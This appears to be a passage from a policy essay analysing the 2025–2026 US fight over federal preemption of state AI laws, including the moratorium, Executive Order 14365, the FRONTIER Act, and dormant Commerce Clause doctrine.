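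There is too little evidence to say how often companies will offer different versions of a chatbot in different states. Ash is the only well-documented withdrawal, and nine of the 12 companion laws will not take effect until 2027. No published study seems to have compared what the same chatbot does for users in different states, as Tran and colleagues did for website opt-outs. Company announcements are a weak substitute because a company is more likely to publicize a new protection than to mention where it has left one out.

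## The fight over federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

Companies that would find it expensive to make different versions of a product for different states can ask Congress to remove the differences between states' laws. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to oppose those laws. In 2026, members of both parties wrote bills that would replace some state rules with federal ones. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

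### How a federal law could treat one state audit rule

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor for an annual audit. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring an audit every two years. Illinois could keep its annual requirement if the federal law were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, Illinois would have to drop that requirement and developers would need an audit only every other year.

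A savings clause could change that result. If it exempted audit laws enacted before 2027, Illinois could keep its annual audit under a federal ceiling, but California could no longer copy it. If it exempted only laws protecting children, it would not protect Illinois's audit, but it would preserve the audits that California will require of companion chatbots used by minors.

Congress can also preempt state law without replacing it. Illinois's audit requirement would then end, and developers would need no audit. The first federal proposal worked this way.

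### The moratorium and the defense bill

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered most laws that restricted AI or automated decision software but exempted those that made AI easier to use. It did not replace the blocked state laws with federal rules.

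Congress has the constitutional power to preempt state AI laws, but Senate procedure limited how it could do so. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to pause their AI laws to receive part of a new $500 million broadband fund. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

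Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted with the 99 after the deal with Blackburn collapsed, and other Republicans who disliked this version were open to another.

Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By November 19, they were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump had just said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A letter published by the Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025) opposed both a moratorium in the defense bill and a planned executive order. A ban in the bill would have had the force of federal law, but Republican leaders left it out in early December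 after members of both parties objected.

### What the president can do without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal or suspend a state law, so this one told agencies to use powers they already had.

The order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can win only if a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and Trump's preference for a single standard is not a legal basis for striking down a law. The department first intervened against a state AI law in April 2026, in xAI's suit against Colorado.

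The order also used broadband money as leverage, as Cruz had. Congress created a $42.45 billion program in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it, and states expected to have roughly $20 billion left after paying for the networks. The order directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for that remainder, as far as federal law allows. Federal law may not allow much of this, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on federal grants clearly and to relate them to the purpose of the grant, and nothing in the 2021 law concerns AI regulation. But a state that sued might wait years for its money, so the threat could influence legislators even if a court would eventually reject it.

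Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's opposition to each of these moves. EPIC is right that a president cannot erase state AI laws, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because a federal agency can displace state law when Congress has given it power over the subject. However, no statute clearly gives any agency such power over AI models. The order called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI, but that commission regulates communications services such as telephone networks and broadcasting.

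In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement that the order had requested. The order's theory is that a state law requires deception if it makes a company alter a truthful AI output, so the federal ban should override it. The proposal singled out Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already replaced. Under that law, a lender might have adjusted its scoring software to reduce an unjustified gap in scores between white and Latino applicants. It is hard to see who this would have deceived, especially if the lender disclosed the adjustment. A policy statement explains how the agency reads its statute, and judges are free to disagree. The FTC could still use this one to support companies that challenge state laws.

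On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, which has no legal force of its own. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

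Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz responded within days with a bill that would repeal the executive order and protect states' federal funds (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

### Which state laws would the June draft displace?

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined preemption with federal safety rules for frontier developers, based largely on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

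The draft's preemption clause would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). Development means what a developer does before making a model available, including training, testing and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The savings clauses protect generally applicable laws, common-law remedies (including most suits over defective products), and state rules on activities at or after deployment.

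Readers of the draft disagreed about which laws it would preempt. Trahan's office said in a Q&A that the draft would turn the three frontier-model laws into national standards. It said the draft would also preempt California's law on training-data summaries and part of another California law on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper thought that laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected.

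In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expected a much broader effect. He argued that courts would look at what a state law does as well as its wording. The main precedent is a 2012 Supreme Court case on a federal law that barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company can satisfy only by retraining its model might regulate development, even if it mentions only companies that offer chatbots.

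Bullock thought that courts would almost certainly find Texas's AI act and Colorado's replacement law preempted, and that some chatbot laws were at risk. This seems too pessimistic about Colorado, because the savings clause protects state rules on deployment. Colorado's law mainly requires companies to notify rejected applicants, correct wrong data and offer human review, all of which a lender would do after deploying the software. Texas would probably lose its ban on developing AI with certain harmful intentions but keep its ban on deploying it.

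The chatbot laws are harder to classify. A company can add an hourly reminder to a finished chatbot, so a law requiring one should survive. A ban on excessive flattery is less certain to survive, because a company might be able to comply by giving the chatbot new instructions or might have to retrain the model. The Future of Privacy Forum saw the same problem with laws that require changes to how a model is trained or tested. Judges would have had to settle these questions case by case, which might have taken longer than the three years the clause was due to last.

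Opposition came from both parties. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor set by states into a federal ceiling. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft gave developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

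### What the FRONTIER Act takes from the states

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would preempt state laws by subject instead of by stage of development. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

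| Duty | States that require it | What would happen under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Federal duty replaces it |
| Report on each new frontier model | California, New York, Illinois | Federal duty replaces it |
| Report safety incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Federal duty replaces it |
| Independent audit | Illinois | Federal annual audit, with stricter assessments for the largest developers |
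| Register with the state | New York, Illinois | Federal registration probably replaces it |
| Protect whistleblowers | California, Illinois | States probably keep their laws |
| Summarize training data | California | California probably keeps its law |

The last three rows depend on the wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers disclosures about a model's training only when they relate to catastrophic risks, and California's training-data summaries mostly serve other purposes, such as telling authors what kinds of material a developer used. Whistleblower protection is not among the three subjects. According to the summary, the bill also preserves generally applicable laws, rules on deploying and using AI, and laws protecting minors, so it should leave most of the chatbot and hiring laws in force.

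The federal duties are stricter than the state ones in several respects. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which no state law requires. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would report at least every six months.

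The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the risk continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. None of the three states has this power. State attorneys general could choose to receive the developers' reports and could sue for most of the federal penalties.

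The weaknesses are mostly in the timing. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while the market for outside assessments would take years to develop. Simpler duties would also be delayed, since large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law in March 2027, California might immediately lose the ability to enforce its framework requirement, while the federal one would not apply until March 2028. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

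On November 19, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan moved closer to the critics by proposing a federal floor instead of a ceiling.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal rules in their place | Duration of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI | None | Ten years, five in the failed compromise |
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating model development | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Three years |
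| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on disclosure, audits and incidents involving catastrophic risk | Similar duties and emergency orders | No end date |
| Trahan's floor, November 2026 | None that are stricter than the federal rule | A national minimum | Not applicable |

A federal floor would protect people in states whose legislatures never act, but it would do little for developers that want to deal with one regulator, because Illinois could keep its annual audit, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and a fourth state could add another requirement.

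### What courts can do after the pork case

Companies can also challenge a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state burdens on interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers could not turn around in their pens. California eats about 13% of the country's pork and imports nearly all of it, so most of the cost of larger pens fell on farmers in other states. The producers estimated compliance would raise their production costs by 9.2%.

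The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. They did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers, which would have been the easiest way to win. All nine justices rejected the producers' proposed rule, because many ordinary state laws affect how companies elsewhere make their products and the Court did not want to make every such law suspect.

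Their second argument was that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded the benefits to California. They lost that argument 5 to 4, but the majority disagreed on why. Some thought the producers had not alleged a large enough burden. Others thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts should sometimes compare burdens with benefits, so the test survives.

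*Ross* makes a general attack on state AI laws difficult. California's frontier-model law applies equally to a developer in San Francisco and one in Seattle. A developer can object that it has to follow California's rule everywhere, but the pork producers in *Ross* argued much the same and lost. Publishing a framework also costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers would have a much better argument about excessive burdens if a state forced them to retrain a model at a cost of $1 billion.

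Companies might also win against a law that regulates transactions with no connection to the state, a possibility *Ross* left open. California's frontier-model law is more vulnerable to this argument than New York's, which requires a link to the state. Laws that protect a state's own users are the least vulnerable, because a chatbot company that has to change its product for Californians has chosen to serve them.

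Even if the states won completely in court, Congress could still override their laws, because the dormant Commerce Clause restrains states when Congress is silent and does not stop Congress from acting later. After *Ross*, pork producers asked Congress to override California's law.

### Why strict state laws send companies to Congress

Carmakers had gone to Congress in the 1960s for the same reason. In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), a paper on climate policy, J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman argued more generally that companies become more willing to accept federal regulation as state rules grow stricter or less consistent. States can therefore affect when Congress acts and what it passes, even if their own laws do not last.

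Suppose a developer spends 5 to comply with California's law and 1 each on nearly identical laws in New York and Illinois, for a total of 7. A federal ceiling would save it money if compliance cost less than 7. If ten more states passed laws that differed enough to cost 2 each, the total would rise to 27, and the developer would gain from any ceiling that cost less than that. Under a federal floor, it would still have to meet any stricter state rules. Companies therefore have good reason to accept demanding federal duties only if those duties replace the state laws.

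States can weaken the case for a federal law by copying one another closely. Developers had less need for Congress to act after New York adopted California's text. But if they expect later states to add new duties, they may want Congress to set a ceiling first.

The bills since 2025 mostly fit DeShazo and Freeman's account. The moratorium would have removed state laws and offered nothing in return. A year later Obernolte, who had supported it, was offering audits and incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act added emergency powers. In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

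The federal offers improved only partly because of state laws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and Bullock notes that Trahan cited it as a reason for supporting federal legislation. Republicans also needed Democratic votes after failing to pass preemption through reconciliation and the defense bill. Still, much of the text came from the states. Bullock found that parts of the June draft's transparency rules were copied almost word for word from California's law, and its outside audits resembled a requirement that Illinois legislators had just passed. A few states had thus moved the federal proposals toward their own standard, creating a race to the top through Congress rather than through firms' products.

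### Did the threats deter states?

The threat of federal preemption could discourage state legislatures from spending time on laws that may not survive. It could also lead some legislators to move faster, so that their law is in force before Congress decides which state rules to keep or copy.

Suppose a law brings a state benefits worth 2 a year, and writing and passing it takes effort worth 5. If the chance of preemption is 10% a year, the law should last about ten years and bring benefits worth 20, so it is worth passing. If the chance is 50%, the law should last about two years and bring only 4, which is less than the effort it takes. But a legislature that copies another state's law might need effort worth only 1, so the law would still be worth passing. Threats of preemption should therefore discourage new kinds of law more than copies, and should matter less where legislators think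 the federal government will leave the subject alone.

State lawmaking since the order roughly fits this prediction. By Brennen's count, states passed about 10% fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, though such a small drop could easily have had other causes. Ten fewer states passed any AI laws, but the legislative calendar probably explains four of the ten, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota passed AI laws in 2025 and have no regular sessions in even-numbered years.

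The clearest sign of deterrence is in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill in 2026 that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February the White House told the state's Senate leadership that it categorically opposed the bill, which did not become law. In Florida, the state Senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but the House did not take it up in the regular session. The House speaker preferred to leave the subject to the federal government. A Republican president's opposition should matter most in states like these.

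Democratic states were much less cautious. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order, and Illinois added the country's first audit requirement for frontier developers the following summer. In June, the Associated Press reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

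Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states passed chatbot laws. The order's exemption for child safety may have helped, since a Republican legislator could vote for such a law without defying the president. There is little evidence that any state hurried to legislate before Congress did, although Illinois's audit law reached the governor just before the June draft appeared.

The order probably changed which laws Republican states passed more than the total. Brennen's counts omit any bills the order deterred legislators from writing, so its effect may have been larger than it looks.

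### The case for a single national standard

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not stay in the state where the developer trained the model. A state that sets rules for the whole country burdens people who cannot vote for its legislators. Both arguments favor leaving the decision to Congress. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted "uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Obernolte.

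Bullock's argument about expertise is stronger. Under Illinois's law, developers choose and pay their auditors, who may compete by being easy to satisfy. Bullock calls this a race to the bottom. A federal agency with technical staff could license auditors and revoke the license of any that approved everything, but Illinois's law does not give any state agency clear power to write licensing rules for auditors.

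The federal government may also need a lawful way to act in an emergency. Bullock recounts that on June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Congress had not designed those powers for AI models, and the company had no established way to contest the decision, a problem California could not have solved.

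These arguments are strongest for catastrophic risks. They are much weaker as a case for preempting laws about hiring software or chatbots for children, because those laws aim to protect a state's own residents and companies can often follow different rules in different states.

### The case for a federal floor

A federal floor gives everyone a minimum level of protection while letting states try stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act's audit provision shows why that is useful. California's legislature dropped an audit requirement in 2025, Illinois enacted one in 2026, and the idea reached Congress within weeks. If Congress had passed a ceiling based on California's law in 2025, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement.

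Developers would reply that a federal floor leaves the patchwork of state rules in place and adds another layer. That objection is serious if companies face fifty different audits, but weaker if they can satisfy the rules with a single document. Congress could reduce the duplication by letting one federal incident report count in every state. California's law already allows this for its own reporting requirement if the federal rule is strict enough.

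### The case for leaving the matter to the states

The best reason for Congress to wait is that legislators do not yet know which AI rules work. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination after two years, before most companies had spent much on complying. A similar mistake in a federal ceiling would have affected the whole country, and states could not have tried anything better. The 31 years between the *Marquette* ruling on credit card interest and the CARD Act suggest that federal mistakes can also last a long time.

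States have also passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. Bullock, who wants a federal framework, worries that a broad ceiling would freeze the rules of 2026 while models become more capable. An end date helps only if Congress lets the ban expire. The June draft's audits would have expired with its preemption, so a later Congress would have had to renew both or lose both.

But leaving everything to the states becomes riskier as models become more dangerous. No state can inspect foreign developers effectively or use classified intelligence about weapons. A narrow federal ceiling on catastrophic-risk rules, taking effect only as the federal duties begin, therefore seems easier to defend than a general moratorium or no federal law. For chatbots, hiring and lending, a federal floor is more attractive because there is evidence that companies can follow different state rules.

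### The end of one Congress and the start of another

News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. LegiScan shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

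The lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and that date, is the Republicans' last chance to pass preemption while they control both chambers. They have 53 seats in the Senate, so they need at least seven other senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Democrats have little reason to supply those votes weeks before they gain more power, unless they get a great deal in return. Republicans could still try to add preemption to the defense bill, since must-pass bills often carry unrelated provisions, but that failed in 2025.

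Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers from January. They think this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Axios reported in June that if Democrats won the House, the party's own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the starting point. The House Democratic Commission on AI had opposed the June draft within hours of its release.

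But Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to restrain members who want heavy regulation and sees room for a light federal law. Broad preemption is also unlikely, because Democratic leaders can keep it from reaching a vote. Trump could veto a law that only sets federal minimum standards, because it would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. A narrow trade like the FRONTIER Act's, which would preempt the states' frontier-model rules in exchange for stronger federal duties, looks like the most plausible bargain. It would leave nearly all other state AI laws in force.
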